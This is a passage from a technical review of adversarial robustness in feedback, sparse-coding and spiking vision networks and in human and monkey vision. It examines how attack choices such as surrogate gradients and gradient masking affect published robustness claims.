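SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Huang and colleagues judge each network by its lowest accuracy, which gives CNN-F a lead of more than six points. Weak attacks probably account for part of this lead. PGD through all passes targets the output used to measure accuracy, yet it reduced the averaged network's accuracy less than PGD on the first pass alone. In a version that reconstructed an earlier layer, accuracy was 45.6% under the first-pass attack and 67.4% under the attack through all passes. Huang and colleagues say the full attack is weak because it has to approximate the gradient of the switching ReLU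 and because the unrolled network is several times deeper.

The SPSA results support the same conclusion. On the ordinary CNN, attacks with exact gradients cut accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA, which estimates gradients. On CNN-F with the last-pass output, they cut it by only two points more, and SPSA did far more damage to CNN-F than to the CNN. If better gradients helped against CNN-F as much as they do against the CNN, CNN-F would lose its lead.

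The comparison between CNN-F and an ordinary CNN is uneven in two other ways. CNN-F has a similar number of parameters because it reuses the forward weights, but it does several times as much computation. It was also trained to reconstruct clean features from attacked images, a training signal that an ordinary CNN cannot use.

### Predify and the separate terms

Choksi and colleagues tested whether feedback could help a classifier that was already trained. They froze the weights of VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and added feedback connections trained to reconstruct each layer's activity on clean images. Before the first feedback update, each modified network behaves identically to the original, so any later change in its outputs must come from the feedback loop.

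Under Gaussian noise, accuracy improved over successive passes. The reconstructed images also moved closer to the clean originals, although the feedback connections had never received noisy images in training. On a benchmark of 19 kinds of corruption, the default settings (β = 0.8, λ = 0.1, α = 0.01) helped with several kinds of noise but not on average. Tuned settings did help on average. In residual networks, the same loop helped when the experimenters tuned the settings to each type of noise, but they struggled to find one combination that worked for all of them.

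Choksi and colleagues took 1,000 images that the network classified correctly at every time step and attacked it with the basic iterative method, which is much like PGD, using a fixed target class for each image. The attack's success rate tended to fall over the time steps, with a few reversals. On 100 images, EfficientNetB0 with feedback showed a similar trend under a form of PGD and under HopSkipJump. Because HopSkipJump doesn't use gradients, masked gradients are less likely to explain the whole effect. But unrolling the network to later time steps also makes it deeper and harder to attack with gradients, and the comparison at time step 0 uses less computation. The researchers acknowledge that their networks remain far less robust than those with the best defences.

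Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, tested the terms of the update separately. They unrolled a three-layer network for ten steps and measured the median input change that two iterative white-box attacks needed to fool it. The network was deterministic, so no averaging was needed. Fooling networks with a larger feedback term took larger changes than fooling the feed-forward version. The error term didn't improve robustness by itself, and slightly reduced it when added to a network with feedback.

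That is the opposite of the two-pixel example, where the error term repaired the image and feedback could block the repair. The error term could repair the image there because the reconstruction ignores the fragile second pixel. Alamia and colleagues suggest that in their network the prediction errors emphasise the perturbation, which the feedback had not learned to handle. So whether the error term helps depends on what the feedback connections can reconstruct.

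In their noise experiments, the feedback networks beat all the larger feed-forward controls, which had bigger filters, more features or more layers. This comparison favours feedback, though, because they fitted the strengths of the terms separately to each type and level of noise but trained the feed-forward networks only on clean images. In deeper networks, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 6 points for a residual network and by more than 20 for EfficientNetB0 under the strongest Gaussian noise. The adversarial tests didn't include the larger controls.

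### Feedback combined with random silencing

Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, designed a better-controlled comparison. All the networks had three convolutional layers, processed a CIFAR-10 image for ten steps and classified it at each step. Lateral connections fed each layer's previous activity back into that layer. In half of the networks, the top layer also sent feedback to the bottom layer, where a trained convolution merged it with the incoming signal. The networks were trained only to classify correctly, with no reconstruction target for the feedback.

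The second variable was dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen units to zero. Greco and colleagues silenced each unit with probability 0.5 at every layer and step to mimic the variability of nerve cells. The lateral and feedback connections carried the resulting activity, so a random disturbance at one step could affect later ones.

They trained ten networks for each of the four combinations so that one lucky starting point wouldn't decide the result. They gave the networks without feedback wider layers to match the number of parameters, which came to 1.57 million without feedback and 1.59 million with it. By the published layer sizes, the feedback networks perform roughly a fifth more multiplications per step, so computation was close to matched as well. But the networks they call "feedforward" still have lateral loops, so the experiment isolates the effect of top-down feedback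 and can't show how either kind compares with a network without any recurrence.

On clean images, all four kinds reached about 70% accuracy, and those without feedback were slightly more accurate. Greco and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to between 5% and 95% of the pixels. As the noise increased, feedback made networks without dropout less accurate but networks with dropout more accurate, and those with both were the most accurate of the four kinds. The noise was different at each of the ten steps, so any network with memory might average it out.

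An adversarial image stayed the same at every step. Networks with both feedback and dropout again did best as the attacks grew stronger. But feedback also helped networks without dropout against strong attacks, so the paper's claim that feedback improves robustness only with dropout fits the noise results but not the adversarial ones. The differences under attack were modest, with all four kinds of network scoring roughly between 34% and 40% at ε = 0.05, the largest change tested.

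More importantly, Greco and colleagues ran FGSM on a separate two-layer CNN and showed the resulting images to all the networks, so the attack never used the gradients of the networks being tested. This measures whether adversarial examples transfer between networks, and a low transfer rate is weak evidence of robustness, as the tests of state-space models showed.

A direct test would run PGD through all ten steps. Dropout normally operates only during training, and Greco and colleagues don't say whether they left it on during testing. If it was on, the attacker would also need to average over complete runs.

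### Why silencing might help feedback

Greco and colleagues propose that dropout and feedback complement each other. Dropout stops units from depending on particular other units, which spreads information over many units but makes activity more variable. Feedback then uses information from the higher layer to confine this activity to a small number of directions, so that disturbances in other directions have less effect.

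They checked this by estimating how many independent directions the first layer's activity occupied before and after feedback entered it. The number fell on clean, noisy and adversarial images in networks with dropout, but only on noisy images in networks without it. When images were noisy or adversarial, class information was also easier to read from small groups of units in the networks with dropout.

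These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it, and one counts against it. On noisy images, the feedback networks with dropout were more accurate than those without, yet their activity after the merging step occupied more directions. A simpler possibility is that dropout trains the feedback connections to correct disturbances, because it disturbs the network's internal state at every step. A network trained on clean images without dropout rarely has a disturbed state to correct.

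Dropout alone does not seem to be enough for robustness to noise. In *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, randomly silencing the ReLU outputs of CNNs did not substantially improve their accuracy on noisy handwritten digits. Dropout may also be unnecessary. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* found that top-down connections improved robustness to Gaussian noise, and according to Greco and colleagues, none of the earlier studies of this kind used dropout. They note that the networks compared in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* had different numbers of parameters, so the disagreement remains open. Choksi and colleagues' feedback also reduced the effect of noise, perhaps because training it to reconstruct clean activity gave it a definite target.

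### Feedback or extra computation

*Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* compared CORnet-S, which repeats computations within its layers but has no top-down feedback, with two feed-forward networks. One had the same number of layers as CORnet-S, and the other had extra layers to match its number of operations. After training on strongly blurred images, CORnet-S and the deeper network were almost equally robust to degraded images, while the shallower network benefited much less from that training. Without the deeper network for comparison, recurrence could have seemed responsible for a gain that extra depth also provides.

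*Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) tests a newer design, which feeds high-level activity back to the input of a deep network for five steps. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the feedback network classified 41.8% correctly without noise, against 36.3% for the feed-forward network. At the highest noise level, the figures were 27.8% and 26.0%. The feedback network was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell by 14 points with noise, while the feed-forward network's fell by 10. Calhas and Oliveira interpret the feedback network's lead as greater robustness, though a general gain in accuracy fits the results at least as well. The feedback network also made five passes through its layers, and the comparison tested noise rather than attacks.

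Predictive coding can also be a separate stage that cleans a classifier's inputs, and the choice of attack then matters even more. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, after cleaning, a classifier recognised 81% of the adversarial digits that had fooled it, and a convolutional classifier recognised 84%. But the attacks targeted only the classifier, whereas an adaptive attacker would differentiate through the cleaning stage and the classifier together. The figures also cover only digits whose originals the predictive-coding network had classified correctly, about 74% of the test set.

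### Sparse coding

Sparse-coding networks also reconstruct their input, but they try to do so with few active units. Each unit i has a feature φ_i, which is a small pattern of pixels, and the network looks for activities a_i that minimise

½ · ‖x − Σ a_i φ_i‖² + s · Σ a_i, with every a_i ≥ 0

The number s is the price of activity. A standard way to find the minimum is to repeat the update

a_i ← ReLU(a_i + η · (φ_i · e − s))

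where e is the part of the image not yet reconstructed and η is a small step size. This is a recurrent ReLU network. If all units start at zero, its first pass is an ordinary ReLU layer. In later passes, units with overlapping features compete, because each one removes from e whatever it has already explained.

Suppose an ordinary layer and the sparse-coding network both have features φ_1 = (1, 0) and φ_2 = (0.8, 0.6) and threshold s = 0.3, and both receive the image (1, 0). In the ordinary layer, both units respond, at 0.7 and 0.5. In the sparse-coding network, unit 1 settles at 0.7 and leaves an error of (0.3, 0). The match between this error and φ_2 is 0.24, below the threshold, so unit 2 switches off.

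If an attacker raises the second pixel by δ, unit 2 in the ordinary layer immediately rises by 0.6δ. In the sparse-coding network, nothing changes until δ reaches 0.1, because competition between the units cancels smaller changes completely. Beyond that point, unit 2 rises 1.67 times as fast as δ, nearly three times its rate in the ordinary layer, and unit 1 falls. At δ = 0.3, unit 1 has an activity of 0.43 and unit 2 has 0.33. Changes to the first pixel face no such threshold, because unit 1 follows that pixel directly.

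The flat stretch protects against small changes to the second pixel. As with the latch, it also hides larger changes from a gradient attack that starts at the clean input.

Researchers have connected sparse coding with both feedback and classification. Huang and colleagues describe how Sulam and colleagues derived a classifier from sparse codes in several layers, which a recurrent convolutional network can compute. Choksi and colleagues discuss a predictive-coding network by Boutin and colleagues with an added sparsity constraint. This network coped well with noisy images, but only in reconstruction tests, which can't show whether a classifier using its sparse codes would resist an attack.

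## Spiking networks

Spiking networks take the flat stretch in the sparse-coding example to an extreme. Their units send either a 1 or a 0 at each time step, so most very small input changes leave every signal unchanged, and the exact gradient of those signals is zero. Engineers value these networks because chips designed for spikes use little energy. Some researchers concluded that spiking networks were naturally hard to attack.

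### The integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its internal state is a single number v, which represents the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. At each step, the neuron keeps a share τ of its old voltage and adds its weighted input I_t. It sends a spike if the result reaches a threshold V, and then resets to zero:

u_t = τ · v_{t−1} + I_t
s_t = 1 if u_t ≥ V, otherwise 0
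v_t = u_t · (1 − s_t)

Let τ be 0.5 and V be 1, and hold the input constant for six steps. The table shows the voltage u before any reset:

| Input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.855 | 0.998 | 1.069 (spike) | 0.570 | 0.855 | 1 |
| 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.858 | 1.001 (spike) | 0.572 | 0.858 | 1.001 (spike) | 2 |

Increasing the input by 0.002, about half of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, doubles the number of spikes. The number then stays the same until the input reaches 0.667. The spike count is therefore constant except at a few input values, where it jumps.

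In a neuron without leak that subtracts the threshold after a spike instead of resetting to zero, the staircase approximates a ReLU. With V = 1 and a constant input I between 0 and 1, the neuron fires I·T times in T steps, rounded down. It never fires for negative inputs, and it fires at every step for inputs above 1. Its firing rate is thus a ReLU rounded down to a multiple of 1/T and capped at 1. This is why engineers can convert a trained ReLU network into a spiking one by keeping the weights, swapping the units and adjusting the thresholds. The similarity is also a reason to expect attacks on ReLU networks to carry over to spiking networks.

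A spiking network is recurrent even if its signals only travel forwards, because its voltages carry over from one step to the next. If the voltages start at zero for every image, an attacker can unroll the steps as usual, and the remaining obstacle is the threshold.

### Surrogate gradients

The threshold's derivative is zero everywhere except at V, where it doesn't exist. Backpropagation through it would therefore give zero, for training as well as for attacks. The standard solution is a surrogate gradient. The forward pass keeps the threshold, but the backward pass replaces its derivative with a bump such as the triangle

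max(0, w − |u − V|) / w²

where w is the width. Neurons close to the threshold then contribute most to the gradient, and neurons farther away than w contribute nothing.

An attacker can use the surrogate gradient from training, but it may point the wrong way. Suppose one neuron is 0.02 below its threshold, and brightening a pixel would make it fire, which favours a wrong class. Brightening also raises three other neurons by the same amount. These favour the correct class, but they are 0.5 below their thresholds, too far for the permitted change to make them fire. With w = 1, the first neuron contributes 0.98 to the gradient and the other three contribute −1.5 in total, so the attacker darkens the pixel and fails. With w = 0.25, the first contributes 3.68 and the others contribute nothing, so the attacker brightens the pixel and succeeds. But a narrow surrogate gives no gradient at all if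 every neuron is farther than w from its threshold.

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, measured how much the choice of surrogate gradient matters. They attacked networks with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and changed only the surrogate used in the backward pass. On one undefended CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel (about 8/255), the attack succeeded on 17.4% of correctly classified images with one surrogate and 94.6% with another. No surrogate was best on every network. An exponential one was among the two weakest on the CIFAR-10 network but the strongest on ImageNet networks.

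### The early claim and how researchers tested it

The subtitle of Sharmin and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, attributes this robustness to discrete input coding and nonlinear activations. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2023) summarises early findings that spiking networks resisted black-box attacks better than their non-spiking counterparts, that networks trained directly with spikes were more robust than converted ones, and that coding pixels as spike rates tended to help. But the white-box tests, including those in the 2020 paper, used only the surrogate gradient from training.

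Özdenizci and Legenstein replaced that surrogate with an ensemble of 19 backward passes, including triangles, exponentials and rectangles of various widths. They counted an image as fooled if any of the 19 attacks succeeded. Their own spiking networks came from ReLU networks with three kinds of adversarial training, which they converted and then fine-tuned on adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. All columns after the second refer to the same spiking network:

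| Training of the ReLU network | ReLU network | Training surrogate | Examples from the ReLU network | Rate-based gradient | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.2 | 37.4 | 29.8 | 16.4 | 13.2 |
| TRADES | 32.9 | 62.0 | 38.2 | 26.5 | 19.7 |
| MART | 27.5 | 49.9 | 32.3 | 24.5 | 17.8 |

Every spiking network appears much more robust than the ReLU network it came from when attacked with the training surrogate, but less robust when attacked with the ensemble. Examples made on the ReLU networks did more damage than the white-box attack with the training surrogate, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. They also show that examples can transfer from a ReLU network to a spiking one, though here the two networks were closely related. Xu and colleagues found low transfer between spiking networks and other architectures in general.

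*Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced the rate-based gradient. They observed that layers pass information mainly through their firing rates, so their attack ignores the timing of individual spikes and computes the gradient between the average rates of successive layers.

The ensemble has an advantage over a single attack because it gets 19 attempts per image. In a one-step FGSM test on the first network in the table, however, most of the drop in accuracy came from choosing a better gradient. Accuracy was 53.6% with the training surrogate, 39.3% with the best single backward pass and 33.9% with the ensemble. The spiking networks were also less robust than the ReLU networks when both faced stronger attacks. AutoAttack left the three ReLU networks with 16.6% to 27.6% accuracy, while the strongest ensemble attack left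 the spiking networks with 9.2% to 16.1%. This difference may be partly due to the spiking networks' fine-tuning, which used only weak, single-step attacks.

Published defences lost accuracy too. SNN-RAT, an adversarial training method for spiking networks, fell from 21.2% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10 when the ensemble replaced the training surrogate in a seven-step PGD attack. Against HIRE, another such method, Xu and colleagues' attack success rate on CIFAR-100 was 26.2% with the worst surrogate and 95.9% with the best. Since the network's clean accuracy was 66.1%, its accuracy under attack would have been about 49% and 3%, respectively. Their most robust network was adversarially trained with extra images from an image generator. It resisted attacks using the best surrogate on 44% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, but its clean accuracy was only 66.8%.

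Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, confirmed the pattern on networks with 90% of their connections removed. Under FGSM, the ensemble reduced one network's accuracy to 41.1%, while the training surrogate reduced it to 54.8%.

### Surrogates fitted to the network

Instead of trying many widths, an attacker can measure which width suits the network. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses a bell curve whose width is the standard deviation σ of the voltages in the running network:

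exp(−(u − V − σ/2)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

The curve is wide when voltages vary widely, because a disturbance can then make even a neuron far from its threshold cross it. The shift of σ/2 compensates for most neurons being below the threshold. Without the shift, the attack would focus mostly on neurons it could switch on and neglect those it could switch off.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the network was trained. In a test on five copies of a network, each trained with a different standard surrogate, FGSM succeeded on 29% to 73% of images with the matching surrogate and on 80% to 85% with the voltage-dependent one. Against an undefended network, PGD succeeded almost every time with either surrogate. Against an adversarially trained network, the voltage-dependent surrogate raised PGD's success rate from 28.2% to 62.2%. If those rates count only images that the network had classified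 correctly, switching surrogates lowered its accuracy under attack from about 65% to 34%.

The same experiments show that testing only one alternative is risky. On an ImageNet transformer, the rate-based attack succeeded on 2.8% of images, while PGD with the training surrogate succeeded on 99.9%. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes gradient-based evaluation as unreliable because gradients vanish, and proposes a surrogate that keeps adapting its shape.

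### Networks trained with random feedback

Some spiking networks learn through fixed random feedback weights, as in feedback alignment, or through a separate error signal for each layer. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, found that attacks using these training signals made such networks look more robust than networks trained with backpropagation. To check the cause, they replaced the correct weights in an attack's backward pass with random ones, layer by layer. The attack grew weaker as they replaced more layers.

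Lin and Sengupta's hybrid attack copies the trained weights into a network of the same shape and backpropagates through the forward weights, using a surrogate gradient only for the threshold. It was stronger than attacks that backpropagate through the random feedback weights on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and event-camera recordings of gestures. They conclude that the earlier advantage was largely an artefact. In the white-box case, the copy computes the same function as the target, so the hybrid attack is a white-box attack with a better gradient.

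Networks with additional recurrent connections usually lost less accuracy under the hybrid attack than those without, and spiking networks lost less than ReLU networks. Both results come mainly from single-step attacks, with PGD limited to three steps. Given the ensemble results, they are weak evidence that recurrence or spiking adds robustness.

### Leak, coarse coding and few time steps

Three features of spiking networks could make them more robust for reasons unrelated to gradients. One is leak, which makes old errors fade and keeps weakly driven neurons silent. In the example above, a constant input below 0.5 never causes a spike, however long it lasts. But leak doesn't protect a neuron that is already close to firing. Bu and colleagues compared different amounts of leak and concluded that leaky neurons don't provide strong enough security. In Özdenizci and Legenstein's tests on TinyImageNet,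 a set of small photographs with 200 classes, three defences were all slightly less robust with leak than without. However, the leak was only 1% per step, and the reset rule also differed between the versions with and without leak.

The case for coarse input coding is stronger. Poisson coding turns each pixel into a random series of ones and zeros, where the pixel's brightness is the probability of a one. Over four steps, the average for a medium-grey pixel typically varies by 0.25, eight times as much as a change of 8/255. The protection is incomplete because this noise partly cancels across many pixels. In the tests of the voltage-dependent surrogate, the best PGD attack succeeded on 42% of images with Poisson coding and on all of them without it. Poisson coding also lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 77%. We would need to test it against attacks that average their gradients over many random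 codings before counting this as robustness. Özdenizci and Legenstein averaged over two codings when they attacked a Poisson-coded network on TinyImageNet. The network kept 11.9% accuracy, compared with 0.05% for an undefended network with ordinary coding.

Using few time steps makes the staircase coarser, so some changes have no effect while others add a whole spike. There is little sign that this makes networks more robust overall. In the tests of the voltage-dependent surrogate, attack success didn't depend on the number of steps. In Özdenizci and Legenstein's leaky network, accuracy under attack rose slightly, from 16.3% to 19.7%, when they increased the number of steps from 8 to 30.

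Only neurons near the threshold can change their output after a small disturbance, so moving voltages away from it should make a network more robust. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduced the number of such neurons by 40% and reports better accuracy under attack than an undefended network, which had only 5.9% accuracy under FGSM. But moving voltages away from the threshold also reduces the gradient an attacker gets from a narrow surrogate, so it is hard to tell real protection from gradient masking without varying the surrogate.

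The same difficulty affects *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025). It attributes the robustness of an undefended design called SEW-ResNet to sparse gradients (most entries are close to zero) and reports a check for masking. But the exact gradient of any spiking threshold is zero almost everywhere, whether or not the network is robust. Xu and colleagues fooled an undefended SEW-ResNet on 93% of CIFAR-10 images and almost all CIFAR-100 images. Differences in training may partly explain the conflicting results.

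Attacks that don't use gradients avoid the surrogate problem, but they can miss weaknesses too. In Schmolli and colleagues' comparison, the sparse spiking network was less accurate than its ReLU counterpart after 500 queries of the Square attack (52.3% against 61.1%), but more accurate after 5,000 (36.3% against 32.7%). Özdenizci and Legenstein's first network kept 50.2% accuracy under Square, but only 13.2% under the white-box ensemble.

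### Adding, removing and shifting events

The pixels of an event camera report changes in brightness as they happen. Each event consists of a position, a time and a sign for brighter or darker. Software often groups the events into short frames in which each entry is 1 if an event occurred and 0 if not. An attacker can only flip such an entry, not change it by 8/255, so the natural budget is the number of flips.

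*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* also includes an attack for this setting. The attack first uses gradients to shortlist entries whose flip should reduce the correct class's lead. It then tries each flip on the network and keeps those that do, which corrects some of the surrogate's mistakes. Once the network gives a wrong answer, the attack removes the least useful flips while the answer stays wrong. On event-camera versions of CIFAR-10 images, the attack fooled a network on 82 of 100 recordings with fewer than 800 flips, or 0.24% of the entries. With no limit on flips, it succeeded on all 100 and needed a median of 303 flips, compared with 491 for an earlier attack, SpikeFool.

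An attacker can also move an event in time, which leaves the total number of events unchanged. Suppose each incoming event adds 0.7 to the voltage of the neuron with τ = 0.5 and V = 1. Two events in consecutive steps raise the voltage to 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, and the neuron fires. If the second event arrives one step later, the voltage reaches only 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875, and the neuron does not fire. A network that only counted events would give the same answer in both cases, so this attack works only because the neuron's state depends on when its inputs arrive.

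*Time Is All It Takes* (2026) attacks event-driven networks by retiming spikes, and *PAFS* (2026) describes other attacks that target both firing rates and timing. Vulnerability to timing changes can also be unevenly distributed, as *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) reports.

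## Evidence from human, monkey and fly vision

People recognise the objects in most adversarial photographs that fool artificial networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, also note that the visual cortex has many times more feedback than feed-forward connections. If this feedback explains people's robustness, adding it to artificial networks should protect them too. Tests of artificial networks with top-down feedback have given mixed results, so evidence from brains could help show whether feedback protects against attacks.

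### The case for protective feedback

There is good evidence that brains use feedback to recognise difficult images. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) recorded from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of object recognition. Feed-forward networks explained about half of the image-driven variation at the start of the IT response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared. By then, the objects in many of the difficult images had become identifiable from the neurons' activity.

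According to *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, neurons respond selectively to partly hidden objects 50 to 100 milliseconds later than to fully visible ones. A mask, a high-contrast pattern shown just after the image, impairs recognition of partly hidden objects more than recognition of fully visible ones. Researchers use masks because they are thought to disrupt feedback while leaving the first forward pass intact.

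This evidence concerns clutter and hidden objects, not attacks, and it doesn't rule out that recurrent connections help only by adding computation. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested 15 artificial networks on images that people are thought to need feedback to recognise. Accuracy depended mainly on network size, whether or not the network was recurrent.

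The argument's main weakness is that nobody can backpropagate through a brain. Researchers have therefore tested human robustness mainly by showing people adversarial examples made for artificial networks, and it is only weak evidence of robustness if few of those examples fool them.

Brain scans are also hard to interpret. In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) scanned three volunteers, one of them an author, as they viewed photographs for two seconds each. Some photographs had small changes that made AlexNet, an early convolutional network, misclassify them. The relationships between brain responses to different images were similar for the altered and original photographs, consistent with what people saw. This could be because the brain corrected the attack, or because changes made for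 AlexNet never had much effect on the brain.

### Adversarial images shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tried to improve transfer to people by designing their images against ten convolutional networks at once. They also gave the networks a first layer that blurred the parts of the image away from its centre, as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, enough for people to notice. The 38 participants saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten masks of 20 milliseconds each. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

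As a control, the experimenters turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped perturbation had the same size and statistics, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the adversarial images than with this control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data and estimates the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points.

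In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might have to choose "cat" or "dog" for an image of an aeroplane that the experimenters had altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make images harder to see.

People with unlimited time were generally not fooled, so Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback and lateral connections matter. They propose that feedback may make people more robust, or that people may still be highly vulnerable to attacks that feed-forward networks can't help us find.

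However, their evidence about unlimited viewing was informal. They inspected the images and surveyed 13 people by email about one picture of a spider. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, and people still made errors on 13.5% of adversarial images, against 8.9% of controls. The 4.6-point difference falls within the estimated range for brief viewing. The comparison is rough, since the participants differed and the brief test included other pairs of animals and vegetables, but it gives little reason to think more time removed the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues add that such large perturbations may simply obscure important parts of the image.

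Even a clear difference between brief and unlimited viewing wouldn't isolate the effect of feedback, because longer viewing also gives the eye more light and more time to move around the image. *Time^2* (2026) proposes an experimental framework for separating stimulus time, during which information arrives, from processing time. A simpler approach is to keep the exposure fixed and vary only the mask. Maniquet and colleagues did this by showing cluttered and partly hidden objects for 50 milliseconds, followed by either a mask or a blank screen. The main experiments on adversarial images did not include this comparison.

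Masking also leaves some time for feedback. If signals from the mask travel as fast as those from the image, they reach each visual area about 63 milliseconds later, so any feedback loop that completes a cycle within that time can still affect processing.

### Smaller changes without a time limit

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of only 2 to 16 brightness levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Each of the three experiments had almost 400 participants, and each compared the adversarial image with something different:

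- In one, the other image was altered to make networks less confident in the photograph's true class.
- In another, it had the same perturbation flipped from left to right.
- In the last, it was altered towards a third class, and the experimenters asked about both classes in turn.

On average, people's choices matched the networks' 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect was detectable even with perturbations of two brightness levels. In the third experiment, people's choices matched the perturbation of that size on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the images.

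Forced-choice tests can exaggerate how similarly people and networks see. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can predict the labels networks give to many kinds of adversarial image. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour. It found that the agreement fell almost to chance under tighter controls. The third experiment above is less open to this objection, because people gave different answers about the same two images when the question changed.

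People remained slightly sensitive to adversarial changes even with unlimited time for feedback. Because the effect was small, these results don't show how much feedback helps. Veerabadran and colleagues mention recurrence as only one of four differences between human vision and artificial networks that might explain the small effect. The other three are that human vision learns from richer experience, serves more purposes than classification and represents scenes in three dimensions.

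The source network also mattered. When people compared images made on a transformer with ones made on a convolutional network, they judged the transformer's images closer to the target class about 60% of the time. The transformer's perturbations followed edges in the photographs more closely, which supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer through shared features.

### Attacking neurons in a monkey

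The closest thing to a white-box attack on a brain uses a model of the targeted neurons. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They modeled these sites with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had one output per site. They used PGD to find images that should change a site's response, showed them to the monkey, retrained the model on the recorded responses and repeated this over six days. At the smallest perturbation, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

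They defined the sensitivity of a site with response r as

max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ, for changes δ of Euclidean length up to ε

averaged over images, where σ is the standard deviation of the site's response to ordinary images. Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's IT sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The comparison favoured the monkey, because the attacks on the artificial units used exact gradients. The sites' true sensitivity can only be higher than the measured value.

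With pixel values between 0 and 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73. At 17 of the sites, a change of length 10 raised the average response to images from the least preferred categories to 310 spikes per second, compared with the 216 that preferred images normally produced. The average gap between showing an original and its altered version was 25 minutes, so adaptation to recent images is unlikely to explain the results.

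Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate recognition is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects these errors across many neurons or at a later stage. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that fragile neurons don't imply fragile perception. If recognition depends on the average response of 100 neurons, for example, changing one neuron's response by 10 units moves the average by only 0.1. An attack on the average could push all 100 in the same direction, but Guo and colleagues optimised each image for one site. They also didn't test whether the monkey misidentified the objects.

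The experiment provides little evidence about feedback in particular. Guo and colleagues counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared, which misses most of the later period when feed-forward networks predict IT poorly. Attacks on that later response designed with a feed-forward model would probably be less effective even if the neurons were equally vulnerable, because the model would predict the response less accurately.

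### Images that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, also used adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, but tested what people saw. Participants viewed each image for 200 milliseconds without a mask and chose one of nine animal categories. Changes of length 30 computed on a robust network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes computed on the standard network had almost no effect.

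The limits in these experiments are easier to compare as Euclidean lengths. The table gives the greatest length allowed on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Experiment | Viewing time | Length of change |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms, then masks | 48.7 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, main experiments | unlimited | 3.0 to 24.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 ms, then grey screen | 1 to 10 |
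| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms, no mask | 30 |

Gaziv and colleagues used a smaller change than Elsayed and colleagues and obtained a much larger effect, even though people viewed the images for longer and without a mask. The type of source network therefore matters a great deal. Springer and colleagues' slightly robust networks also produced examples that transferred better between artificial networks. People resist examples from ordinary networks partly because of the attacker's choice of source.

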